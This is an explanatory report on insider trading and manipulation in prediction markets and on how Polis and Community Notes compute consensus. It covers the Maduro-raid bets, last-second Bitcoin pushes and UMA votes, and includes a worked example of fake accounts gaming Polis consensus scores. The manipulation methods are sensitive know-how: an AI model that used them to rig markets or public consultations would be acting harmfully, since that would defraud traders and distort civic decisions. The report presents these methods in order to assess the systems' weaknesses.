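On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* sets out the case against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier who had helped plan the raid. Prosecutors allege that he opened a Polymarket account around 26 December and placed about 13 bets on outcomes such as Maduro's removal and the arrival of US forces by the end of January. He allegedly staked about $33,000 and made about $410,000. Prosecutors also allege that three days after the raid he asked Polymarket to delete the account, falsely claiming that he had lost access to his email.

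Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection for his trial began on 7 December 2026. His lawyers have not conceded that he made the trades. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*, they suggest he could have relied on public information and may argue that the military's rules on such bets were unclear.

On 12 February 2026, Israeli authorities announced that they had indicted a reservist and a civilian over bets on military operations and had arrested several other people. Michigan Public's *Israel accuses two of using military secrets to place Polymarket bets* (2026) describes these as the first publicly known arrests over prediction-market bets allegedly based on military secrets. The authorities did not disclose the names or the bets. JNS's *Israelis indicted on charges of gambling using classified information* puts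 the alleged winnings at hundreds of thousands of shekels. Joseph Grundfest, a law professor and former securities regulator, told Michigan Public that such bets can endanger a trader's own side by signalling to the enemy what is about to happen.

### How common it is

Unlike prosecutors, who can question a suspect, researchers have only the public record of trades. The record shows what each wallet (an account on the system) bought and when, but not who owns the wallet or what the owner knew.

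The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* examines all of Polymarket's settled markets. It defines long shots as bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. If prices are fair, such bets should win at most 35% of the time. Across the exchange they won 14% of the time, but in markets on military action they won 52%. At that rate, someone who pays 35 cents a contract makes an average profit of almost half their stake.

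The 52% figure includes losing bets as well as winning ones, so it is hard to explain as luck. But bets on the same event win or lose together. In the hours before the US strike on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, users placed 19 long-shot bets that paid out, and eight wallets made a combined $1.8 million. That single event therefore produced 19 successes.

A follow-up in August 2026, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, identified 152 wallets active in military markets that had together won more than $8 million. The Reuters reporter Douglas Gillison gives their average win rate as 97.2%, but this figure is inflated because the researchers included only wallets that won at least 75% of their long shots. It is more suspicious that over half of the wallets' owners placed their first long shot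 within two days of opening the account. The criteria missed Van Dyke's alleged account because its owner built up the position slowly.

The August report also found that other traders copy these bets. After one of the suspected insiders bet on US action against Iran in June 2025, an automated trader followed with $200,000 and a large investor with $100,000. David Szakonyi, who runs the group, thinks it is naive to assume that foreign intelligence agencies aren't watching too, Gillison reports.

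In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir looked beyond military markets, scoring trades in more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026 on features such as bet size, timing and profit. The traders they flagged won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million more than chance would explain. Mitts and Ofir call the $143 million a lower bound because their method ignores small bets and all sales. But it could also be too high, since some flagged traders may have been skilful or had other positions that lost money.

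Even $143 million is a fraction of one per cent of the $54.4 billion that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective counts in Polymarket trades since 2021. This may be why ordinary traders have not left, although theory predicts they would. Total volume kept growing through 2026, despite months of headlines about insiders. But most of Kalshi's recent trading was in sports, so total volume is weak evidence of whether people still want to take the other side of a bet on a war.

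### The case for letting insiders trade

Defenders of informed trading say that a prediction market exists to draw out what people know, and that nobody can improve a forecast more than someone who knows the answer. An example from Jindra and Golemac supports this view. On the evening before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize announcement, the price for the eventual winner, Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado, rose from 3.6% to more than 70% within 90 minutes. If traders were acting on a leak of the committee's choice, their trades gave everyone else a far better forecast.

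The line between research and insider trading is also hard to draw. Théo, the French trader who bet on Trump in 2024, had no duty to anyone to keep his private polls secret, and a rule that barred him from trading on them would discourage the research that makes prices accurate.

The public benefits more the earlier the price moves, but an insider wants to buy as much as possible before it does. When the Maduro trader placed the largest bet, shortly before the news broke, the price still implied only an 8% chance that Maduro would fall, so anyone watching it had learned very little. Mitts and Ofir found that a user called Magamyman first bet on the 28 February 2026 US-Israeli strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news, when the price implied a 17% chance. Even if the price had then become perfectly accurate, most civilians and businesses would have had too little time to use it, though an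 air-defence crew might have had enough.

Research on company shares, where insider trading has a longer history, is mixed. Some of the studies that Jindra and Golemac review link insider trading to faster price adjustment. Others find that where authorities enforce the ban more strictly, less insider trading precedes earnings announcements and prices react more strongly to the announcements. The public still gets the information, but everyone gets it from the company at the same time.

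The case for allowing informed trading is strongest where an early leak does little damage. Mitts and Ofir describe a user who bought heavily into contracts on Taylor Swift's engagement in the days before she announced it. People who bet against the engagement lost money, but nobody's safety was at risk. The case is much weaker for military plans, where the harm from a leak falls on people who never traded.

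### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

A trader who can change the outcome can profit without knowing it in advance. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin was worth more at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Someone holding 50,000 of these contracts would receive $50,000 if the price finished even slightly higher. They could therefore profit by buying enough Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price above its starting level, then selling it at a small loss.

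*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, whose price closely follows the average that settles the contract. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each window grew by about 50%. The increase was nearly four times as large in windows where the contract was priced near even odds shortly before the end, when a small push can decide the result. In those windows, about a quarter of the last-second price move reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news would have lasted longer.

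The researchers classified the 10% of windows with the most lopsided late trading, about 1,600 in all, as manipulated. A side with at least a 90% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time in normal windows, but 34% of the time in manipulated windows when the late trading went against it. Over two months, 821 of about 243,000 wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, while small traders lost $7.6 million.

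The orders arrived in a burst at the end, even when the result looked nearly certain, which makes it less likely that traders who had sold the contracts were buying Bitcoin as insurance. Those traders would have bought gradually, and would have had little left to insure by that point. A statistical objection is stronger. Even without manipulation, windows selected for heavy late trading will contain more upsets, because heavy buying raises a price whatever the buyer's motive, and wallets selected for their profits will look like winners.

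A rule change provided a better test. From 14 August, Polymarket settled the contract on Bitcoin's average price over the final 60 seconds, so pushing the price for ten seconds had only a sixth of its former effect. The unusual late trading largely disappeared. In the 79 days before the change, 921 wallets that fitted the researchers' profile made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. In the 79 days after, they made $8,000. Any group chosen for past profits would probably earn less later, but a drop this large is unlikely to come from that alone.

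This attack succeeded against a market that attracted plenty of money and attention. Honest traders could not correct it, because the manipulator had changed the result on which the contract paid. Polymarket addressed the problem with the new rule, which it announced about two weeks after Bloomberg reported the study. The rule leaves honest traders no worse off, but it works only for things that can be averaged, which excludes one-time events such as a raid or an election.

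### A thermometer and a missile report

A trader can alter a thermometer reading more easily than the price of Bitcoin. Polymarket offers contracts on the daily temperature in Paris, and it settled them on readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim's *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* reports that users twice won bets on unexpected temperature spikes in April 2026. Betting on both occasions was more than double the usual amount, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Technicians from Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station, and the service filed a tampering complaint with the police.

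The inspection and the complaint provide some evidence of tampering, but they don't identify a culprit. The sums were modest, with one trader making thousands of dollars, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). A prize of that size can be enough to motivate an attack that may need only a source of heat. Tampering also does damage outside the market, because forecasters use the same readings.

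Other bettors have tried to change the record of an event after it happened. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that a missile had landed in an open area near Beit Shemesh. Polymarket users had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and those who had bet against it wanted him to rewrite the story. His article *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* describes the death threats that followed. One bettor offered him a share of the profits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and he was frightened enough to consider changing the story. He stood by the report and went to the police.

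CTech's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* puts the bet at $23 million. It reports that Polymarket blocked the accounts behind the threats and promised to give their details to the authorities, but this came after the result had come to depend on whether one reporter would give in.

### Who decides what happened

Kalshi decides how its own contracts resolve, including when traders disagree about the outcome. Polymarket's international exchange leaves many disputes to UMA, a system in which the owners of a digital currency vote.

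Someone first proposes a result and puts down a deposit, typically $750. If nobody objects within about two hours, the result stands. If people keep objecting and put down deposits of their own, holders of UMA tokens vote on the question. They vote in secret and reveal their votes afterwards, so that nobody can copy the others. Voters on the winning side earn a reward, and those on the losing side lose a small part of their tokens.

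Votes count in proportion to the tokens behind them. This protects the system from Sybil attacks, because splitting 1,000 tokens among ten accounts brings no extra votes. But it also lets anyone with enough money buy influence, and a token holder may have a bet on the contract in dispute.

UMA rewards voters for agreeing with the majority, and no later event shows whether the majority was right. The design relies on voters choosing the true answer because each expects the others to do so. But a voter who expects the large token holders to choose a wrong answer does better by voting with them.

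This went wrong in March 2025, in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. Traders had exchanged about $7 million of contracts. UMA's voters resolved the market to "yes", although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. People who studied the public record reported that one holder had cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules, but refused refunds because, it said, the market had not malfunctioned.

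A quarter of the votes is not a majority, so other holders must have voted the same way. One well-known trader argued that the large holders had no bets on the contract and chose the answer they expected to win, to collect the reward and avoid the penalty. UMA says it has seen no credible evidence of manipulation. Even if that is right, the vote produced a result that the exchange thought was wrong.

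In August 2025 UMA limited the right to propose results to approved accounts, most of which had a record of accurate proposals. The change should reduce careless proposals, but it left the final vote with the token holders.

### What the exchanges do about it

Roberts (2026), in *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading*, reports that in February Kalshi fined a user for trading on inside information from a job with the YouTube star MrBeast. In March, Kalshi introduced software to block politicians, athletes and others from betting in certain markets. The same month, Polymarket published rules against trading on stolen secrets or illegal tips, and against betting by people who can influence the outcome.

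Candidates for office may have private polls, and they can end their own chances by withdrawing. In April Kalshi banned and fined several who had bet on themselves, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). Campaign staff also have access to private polls, and some told NPR in May that they had made thousands of dollars by trading on them. By July Kalshi had blocked dozens of staff whose names appeared in federal campaign records. At least one staff member got around the block and showed NPR records of the trades.

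Polymarket has a team of 16 investigators led by Shana Bautista, a former FBI official. She told NPR that their software produces hundreds of alerts a day. The team investigated dozens of bets on the 2026 midterms, and an unnamed source said it had referred at least two cases to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives. The Washington Examiner's *Polymarket flags dozens of military insider trading cases to DOJ* reports that the company had also sent the Justice Department dozens of the military-market accounts before the Anti-Corruption Data Collective published its August list. Polymarket says it flagged Van Dyke's trading as well.

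These numbers count the cases that the exchanges caught, so a rise could mean better detection or more cheating. Bautista said her team could potentially identify the trader in every case it had worked on. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective had less success, because services that pool many users' money hid the owners of the wallets it tried to trace. Polymarket's international exchange still lets people trade without proving who they are. By August the CFTC had brought charges in at least three cases, and NPR found in October that the agency had left most of the policing to the companies. None of these measures is supported by evidence as strong as the before-and-after comparison for the Bitcoin rule.

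The Anti-Corruption Data Collective doubts that policing individuals can work. It wants exchanges to check every trader's identity and hold back suspicious winnings. It also wants regulators to ban markets on decisions that a small group makes in private, including military action. Such a ban would end the problem on any exchange that obeyed it, but it would also remove forecasts on the questions where the public has the least other information.

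### From a cancelled experiment to a jury

American politicians faced a similar choice in 2003, when the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market. Traders would forecast political stability, economic growth and military activity in the Middle East. Hanson helped design it. On 28 July, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked the plan at a press conference. They pointed to sample contracts on the project's website, including one on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Wyden called the idea "ridiculous" and "grotesque". The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, before anyone had traded.

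The planned bets were in the tens of dollars by Hanson's account, so few people could have profited much from a secret or an attack. The senators found it intolerable that a government would let people profit from deaths at all. Hanson later compared press articles on the affair and found that the better-informed ones were more favourable to the project, though he was not a neutral judge. The market lost its legitimacy before it could produce a forecast, so its accuracy never became an issue.

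Private companies have since gone much further than DARPA planned. Michigan Public notes that the CFTC bans contracts on war, terrorism and assassination on exchanges it regulates, such as Kalshi, but Polymarket's overseas exchange has offered bets on military strikes and famine. The legal dispute in the United States is now largely about whether such contracts are swaps or ordinary bets. Federal law treats a contract as a swap, a kind of derivative, if its payment depends on an event with potential financial, economic or commercial consequences. Swaps come under the CFTC and federal insider-trading rules, while ordinary bets come under state gambling laws.

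Courts have not settled whether event contracts are swaps. In November, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to stop New York from enforcing its gambling laws against Novig, an exchange for sports contracts (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). Prosecutors in the Van Dyke case argue that contracts on the capture of a president differ from sports contracts because they are "inherently economic", and that this holds even under the test used by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*).

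The judge in that case left the question for the trial. The answer could decide three of the five charges, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026). If the jurors find that the trades were only bets, prosecutors could still rely on wire fraud, which carries the longest sentence. But Mitts and Ofir point out that wire fraud requires the stolen information to have had commercial value to its owner, and a plan for a military raid may have had no such value to the army.

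## Polis, from Taiwan's Uber consultation to town planning

Unlike a market price, a Polis result cannot be checked against later events. The tool's reputation rests largely on a 2015 consultation about Uber in Taiwan, which journalists and researchers often cite as evidence that software can find agreement in a bitter dispute. Judging that claim requires knowing how Polis calculates agreement and what the Taiwanese government did with the result.

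### From votes to a map of opinion

In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the method, which several of them helped develop. An organiser posts a question and usually some opening statements. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time. They can add their own statements of up to 140 characters but can't reply to anyone else's. The organiser can either approve new statements before others see them or let them appear immediately and remove some later.

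Few people will vote on hundreds of statements, so the software chooses which one to show next. It draws at random, but a statement's chance of coming up is proportional to its priority:

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

Here a is the estimated share of voters who agree, p is the share who pass, N is the number of votes so far, and E measures how strongly the statement separates people with different views. The last factor, which helps new statements, starts at 9, falls to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten, and then approaches 1.

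Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, points out that this formula favours agreement. Suppose two statements separate people equally well and have ten votes each, all agreeing with the first and all disagreeing with the second. The first then has 121 times the priority of the second. With 30 votes each, it has 961 times the priority. A few early voters can therefore cause a statement to be shown very rarely. Polis showed statements with equal odds instead of using the formula until January 2018, and did so again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug.

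To draw the map, the software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people leave many statements unanswered, and the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It excludes people who cast fewer than seven votes, unless they have voted on every statement available to them.

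It then applies principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which the rows of a table differ most. Polis keeps two directions and plots each participant as a point. People who voted on few statements have mostly average values and would bunch up in the middle, so the software moves them outwards. For someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements, it multiplies the distance from the centre by the square root of 100/25, which doubles it.

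Finally, a method called k-means divides the points into groups of near neighbours. The software tries two to five groups and picks the number that makes the groups most compact and best separated. It changes the number displayed only after a new number has come out best four times in a row. It never tries a single group, so even people who broadly agree will appear as at least two groups.

A flat map also leaves out much of the variation in votes. In the Uber consultation, the first direction accounted for 22% of it and the second for 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70%.

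### How the consensus score works

For each opinion group, Polis estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement as (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2). The added numbers put a statement with no votes at one half. The consensus score is the product of these estimates over all the groups. Suppose there are two groups and each has cast 100 votes on three statements:

| Statement | Agree in group 1 | Agree in group 2 | Total agreeing | Consensus score |
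|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 20 | 110 | 0.18 |
| Y | 70 | 65 | 135 | 0.45 |
| Z | 95 | 40 | 135 | 0.38 |

Statements Y and Z have the same total support, but Y scores higher because its support is more even. Scoring an item by its support among people who usually disagree is called bridging. Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on the social network X, applies the same idea with different mathematics.

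The score resists the simplest kind of ballot-stuffing. If group 1 brings in 900 more people who vote just as its members do, their votes would overwhelm an ordinary count, but support for X in that group stays at 90% and the score rises only from 0.184 to 0.185.

Attackers do better by posing as members of the other group. If 60 false accounts pass as members of group 2 and agree with X, support for X in that group rises to 80 out of 160 and X's score rises to about 0.45, level with Y. Two more accounts would put X ahead. The attackers could instead disagree with Y, which would cut Y's score to 0.28.

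The score gives each group the same weight whatever its size, which protects minorities from being outvoted but also makes small groups the easiest to manipulate. If only 20 people in group 2 had voted on X, and four of them had agreed, 12 false accounts would have been enough to bring X's score to about 0.45.

To pass as a member of group 2, an account has to vote like one on other statements. An attacker can easily learn how, because the full version of the interface shows which statements best distinguish each group. Sixty accounts casting seven votes each need only 420 clicks. But the false votes might also shift the map and change the groups, which makes the attack less predictable.

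Extra identities are easy to create too. Gelauff notes that Polis prioritises ease of access over identification and usually recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who clears their cookies can return as a new participant. Organisers can require people to log in, but if they don't, an attacker avoids even the few cents that a phone-verified account costs.

### Taxi drivers and Uber, 2015

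In spring 2014, student protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament for about three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. The protest, known as the Sunflower Movement, left the government with little public trust. That December, the minister Jaclyn Tsai attended an event held by g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, and asked them to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. They built vTaiwan, which combined online discussion with public meetings.

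Barry (2016) reports in *vTaiwan* that Tsai offered "binding consultation" in return. The process that emerged wasn't binding, because the government could either act on each point of consensus or explain why it could not yet do so. This is roughly level 1 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues, in which a process informs the authority, except that the government also had to give reasons.

Uber entered Taiwan in 2013, registered as a technology company, but the government considered it an illegal transport business. Audrey Tang, a programmer who helped run vTaiwan and later became digital minister, said the existing process did not work for Uber. The process's legitimacy had rested on all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing, so that nobody in parliament or the press could deny the consensus.

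The Polis vote ran from mid-July to mid-August 2015. It concerned whether UberX, in which drivers use their own cars, should have to follow the same laws as taxis and car-rental firms. The organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and advertised on Facebook to reach a wider range of people. The original page, *UberX 自用車載客*, described the system to participants as a way to find diverse groups and common opinions, not to count heads.

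Sources disagree on the number of participants. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, give 1,737, who cast 47,539 votes. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* gives 3,000, and g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* gives more than 4,000. Small and colleagues analysed 1,238 after excluding those who cast fewer than seven votes.

Moats and Tseng followed the consultation day by day. The software found four opinion groups on the first day, three on the second and two from the third day on. Small and colleagues describe the last two as pro-Uber and anti-Uber, which Moats and Tseng think is too simple. Many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked Uber's low fares and flexible work, and many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted insurance and regulation.

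They also suspect that Polis helped create the division. The question invited a yes-or-no answer, and the split into two groups came slightly before the new statements turned into plain praise or criticism of Uber. But the data can't show whether participants reacted to seeing two camps on the screen or the software picked up a division that was already forming.

Moderators also had a lot of influence. They kept only 98 of the nearly 200 statements participants submitted, removing those they found unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and they often rewrote long ones. In the first days they deleted four that attacked the government for not enforcing the law against Uber, possibly because they were long. A shorter statement, probably written by a moderator, made a similar criticism and added that citizens had no need to give their opinions on the matter. It drew more disagreement than any other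 statement.

The statements with broad support called for safety, liability insurance and fair regulation. Nearly everyone, including taxi drivers, agreed that Uber's arrival was a chance to improve taxis. Agreement depended heavily on wording. For example, members of the anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they accepted that taxi service could be better.

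MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) credits the design of Polis. People could see the two camps but could not reply to each other, so they gradually wrote statements that both camps might support. That was an achievement in such a dispute, but a search for statements that nearly everyone accepts tends to leave the hardest choice aside. In the Uber consultation, that choice was whether people without a taxi licence could go on carrying passengers in private cars.

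The results set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting on 27 August 2015. Gelauff dates the case to 2018, but the meeting's transcript is from 2015 (archive.tw, 2015). According to Tang's figures, reported in Shareable, 1,875 people attended. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register, and to review its insurance with the transport minister. The taxi drivers' association was willing to work with Uber's service for licensed taxis. Taipei's largest taxi company promised better service in exchange for prices that could vary with demand.

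### What became law

On 23 May 2016 the government pledged to ratify the points of consensus. Barry lists four of them, and most made it into regulation:

| Pledge | What followed |
|---|---|
| Taxis need not be yellow | A new category of app-based taxi could be any colour |
| App-based taxis may operate if they don't undercut the meter | Rules of October 2016 set the ordinary taxi fare as the minimum |
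| Apps must show the car, the driver, the estimated fare and customer ratings | The same rules required all of this |
| Operators must report each ride for tax | Uber agreed to pay tax under a separate deal in 2017 |

The Taipei Times (2016) report on the October rules also quotes the transport ministry's plan to keep cracking down on Uber's unlicensed cars. In December parliament raised the maximum fine for illegal taxi services to NT$25 million (about US$785,000) per incident, the highest such fine in the world according to AmCham Taiwan's *Uber Runs Out of Gas in Taiwan* (2017). Uber incurred more than NT$1 billion in fines within a month of the law taking effect and suspended its service in February 2017.

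Uber returned in April under a compromise that let it work through car-rental companies, and it agreed to insure passengers against injury. Taxi companies kept up the pressure. AmCham Taiwan's *Uber on the Brink Again in Taiwan* (2019) reports that the transport ministry reversed the compromise in June 2019 by requiring rental services to charge by the hour or day. Many observers thought the ruling party wanted taxi drivers' support in the 2020 election. An alliance of Uber drivers said it had collected more than 300,000 signatures for keeping the existing arrangement.

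In October 2019 Uber gave in and agreed to work with app-based taxi fleets, Taiwan News reported. Until then, the category that the consultation had helped design had attracted just over 1,000 drivers, compared with Uber's 10,000. Uber now operates in that category.

The consultation therefore affected the law, which most online discussions don't, but it didn't settle the dispute. Tang acknowledged at one point that UberX "did not yet meet these promises" on tax, registration and insurance. It took heavy fines and a change in the rental rules to move Uber into the new category. The taxi industry didn't treat the 2015 consensus as final either. As the stakes rose, both sides turned to lobbying, petitions and elections, which influenced the outcome more than a Polis vote did.

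### Twenty-six cases

The best-known evidence for vTaiwan as a whole comes from g0v, which reports on its project page that the process had handled 26 cases by the end of February 2018 and that 80% of them, or about 21, had "led to some decisive government action". *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) credits vTaiwan with contributing to "26 pieces of legislation", counting every case it discussed as a law.

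A generous count of vTaiwan's successes could treat drafting a bill as "decisive government action," even if the bill never passed. In March 2016, about 450 people used vTaiwan to discuss online alcohol sales, an issue that had deadlocked merchants and child-protection groups for years. They recommended selling through a few approved platforms, accepting only credit cards and having buyers collect the drinks at convenience stores. By late April the government had sent parliament a draft bill based on these ideas. Then a new president took office, her administration withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law.

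The 26 cases also weren't all tests of Polis. vTaiwan used an ordinary discussion forum for its first topic, a law on companies with few shareholders. Discussion began in February 2015, and parliament passed the law three months later. Uber was the twelfth topic. Even in the later cases, the public meetings and official replies may have mattered as much as the software.

The larger problem is how topics were selected. vTaiwan dealt almost entirely with digital policy, such as financial technology and intimate images shared without consent, and the government could refuse to discuss an issue there, as the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, notes. A high rate of action is less impressive if officials mostly choose topics they are ready to act on. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, told MIT Technology Review that the government could have used vTaiwan for pension and labour reform, where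 many more people had something to lose, but it did not.

Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped set up vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth" because the government could ignore the results. Another legislator said vTaiwan had come "close to death" at times. The government put more effort into Join, its own petition platform, which had nearly five million users by 2018, compared with about 200,000 for vTaiwan. An agency that agrees to take part in a Join discussion must answer point by point once a petition has 5,000 signatures, but it doesn't have to do what the petition asks.

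Join also used Polis on more contentious subjects. More than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane people convicted of drunk driving, sexual assault or child abuse. They divided into supporters, opponents and a third group who thought caning too mild. The statements with the broadest support concerned prevention, such as alcohol locks for cars, and did not answer the petitioners' question about caning. MIT Technology Review presents this as people realising that they had been asking the wrong question, which may be so.

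vTaiwan has since lost its official standing. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes it as fully volunteer-run and without direct government support. It still holds consultations, including one in December 2024 on Taiwan's planned law on artificial intelligence.

### What the groups depend on

The Uber consultation is one unusually well-studied Polis conversation. Gelauff found vote records for 271 Polis conversations and analysed the 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear voting period. The median conversation had 332 participants and lasted 11 days. The typical participant cast 28 votes in about four minutes.

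The number of opinion groups in a Polis consultation can change when the clustering is rerun, though reports usually begin with that number as if it were a finding about the public. Polis reported two groups in 75% of the conversations. Gelauff ran the same kind of clustering from scratch on the final votes and got the same number of groups as Polis in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in nine.

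The two can differ because Polis starts each calculation from the result of the previous one. This saves computing time and keeps the display stable, but it makes the final groups depend on the order in which people voted. Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the exported data, which do not include the intermediate steps. The new groups are not necessarily better, but the consensus score is calculated by multiplying across groups, so a different grouping can produce a different list of agreed statements.

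At low stakes this hardly matters. If a city had to carry out whatever came top, the losing side would want to recount the votes, and they could not do that from the exported file. An organiser could avoid the problem by announcing a clustering method beforehand and running it once on the final votes. Gelauff recommends that organisers do their own analysis after the vote closes.

Participants also see only part of the conversation. The median participant voted on 15% of the available statements where organisers let in a steady stream of new ones, and on 93% where they kept the list short. People given a short list also cast slightly more votes in the same time. A short list gives a fuller picture of each person's views, but it lets the organiser decide what people vote on.

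That control is considerable. Across all the conversations combined, fewer than half of participants' statements reached another participant, and organisers rejected almost half. A few very large conversations skew these figures, and in the typical conversation nearly 90% of participants' statements reached someone else. Polis doesn't show participants whether the organiser has accepted their statement, so they may never find out that it was rejected.

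Even with complete votes and honest organisers, Polis may not choose the statements that represent people best. Gelauff describes a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, who showed a nationally representative sample different summaries of a range of opinions. One came from Polis, one from an algorithm based on voting theory, and one from an algorithm that analyses how arguments support or attack one another. Participants felt better represented by the voting-theory summary than by the Polis one. Feeling represented is only part of legitimacy, and nobody in the trial stood to lose money or a job, but the trial directly compared the methods on something Polis is supposed to do well.

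### Bowling Green

Polis can handle large numbers of people. In 2018, more than 33,000 people took part when Aufstehen, a left-wing movement in Germany, used it to ask supporters what the movement should stand for. Austria ran five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 people alongside its national climate assembly in 2022. The AI company Anthropic has also used Polis to draft rules for a language model.

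The best-known recent use of Polis in town planning was in Bowling Green, Kentucky, which had first tried it in 2018. Local leaders expected the population of the city and the surrounding county to double by 2050. In February and March 2025 they asked residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. By the organisers' count, 7,890 people took part, roughly one in 20 of the county's residents. They submitted nearly 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used AI to sort and summarise the results.

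A public meeting on a town plan might attract a few dozen people, so this is a large turnout. But a million votes spread over 4,000 ideas is only about 260 votes each, so about 3% of the participants voted on the average idea. That is enough for a reasonable estimate if those 3% resemble the rest, but the participants were self-selected, not a random sample of residents.

About 2,370 of the ideas won at least 80% agreement. Residents could still disagree about priorities, because Polis lets them vote for more parks, wider roads and lower taxes without saying which should come first. High agreement is also normal. In Gelauff's data, 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. Small and colleagues warn that Polis is poorly suited to ranking options, which a planner with 2,370 popular ideas and a limited budget needs to do.

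The results were advisory, so officials could take up the ideas they liked and leave the rest, and no landowner or builder lost anything when an idea scored well. Bowling Green shows that Polis can gather wishes from thousands of people in a month, but not how it would perform if the top-scoring statement automatically rezoned someone's land.

### No binding test so far

No account of these consultations describes an authority that had to carry out a Polis result against the wishes of a powerful losing party. The Uber consultation comes closest, because the dispute was bitter and the government had made a public promise, but officials still chose which points to adopt and how to word the rules.

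These accounts also do not describe a confirmed attack. Gelauff excluded two of the collected conversations, under 1%, because of concerns about the integrity of the votes. Moats and Tseng mention some indication that advanced users know how to turn the algorithm to their advantage, but report no case where this changed a result. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, keeps a short page called *Criticisms of the Methodology*. It discusses whether Polis is meant to survey opinion or build consensus, and whether seeing results early influences voters, but it does not discuss false accounts.

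This is weak evidence that Polis can resist manipulation. The exported votes are anonymous, so false accounts that vote like real people would be hard to spot. More importantly, few people have had a reason to manipulate the results, because officials can ignore them. If the results were binding, a builder who wanted a zoning change would gain far more from faking them, and 60 false accounts would be no harder to create.

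An organiser who wanted to make a Polis result binding could check that each participant is a real resident and allow one account per person. This would stop most false accounts, but not strategic voting by real residents. For example, a taxi driver who wants a statement to look like common ground can agree with it and vote like an Uber supporter on everything else, which can raise the statement's consensus score.

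vTaiwan had a further safeguard in its public meetings. Uber, the taxi companies and the ministries had to state their positions under their own names, and 60 invented supporters would have been of little use to them there. The meetings also let officials ask whether the groups behind a popular statement would really accept it. But a process that relies on this safeguard can't let the software's score take effect by itself, because the people at the meeting have to be able to overrule it.

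## Community Notes, from pilot to main fact-check

Nobody at X has to approve a Community Note before it appears, whereas officials can ignore a Polis result. Volunteers write short corrections to other people's posts, other volunteers rate them, and a formula that uses bridging, as Polis does, decides which ones the public sees. Politicians and influencers have strong reasons to want particular notes shown or hidden. X publishes nearly all the data, so outsiders can look for attempts to influence the result.

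### From a separate website to the main feed

Twitter, as X was then called, launched the system in January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch. According to *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the think tank R Street, a small group of American users wrote and rated notes that appeared only on a separate site. Little depended on the notes because hardly anyone would read them. In late 2022, around the time Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter renamed the system Community Notes and began showing approved notes directly under posts.

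*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) traces the growth of Community Notes. For most of the first two years, fewer than 1,000 people a month wrote a note. By the second half of 2024, about 40,000 did. The number who write or rate at least one note a month has reached about 605,000. By June 2026, contributors had written 2.75 million notes.

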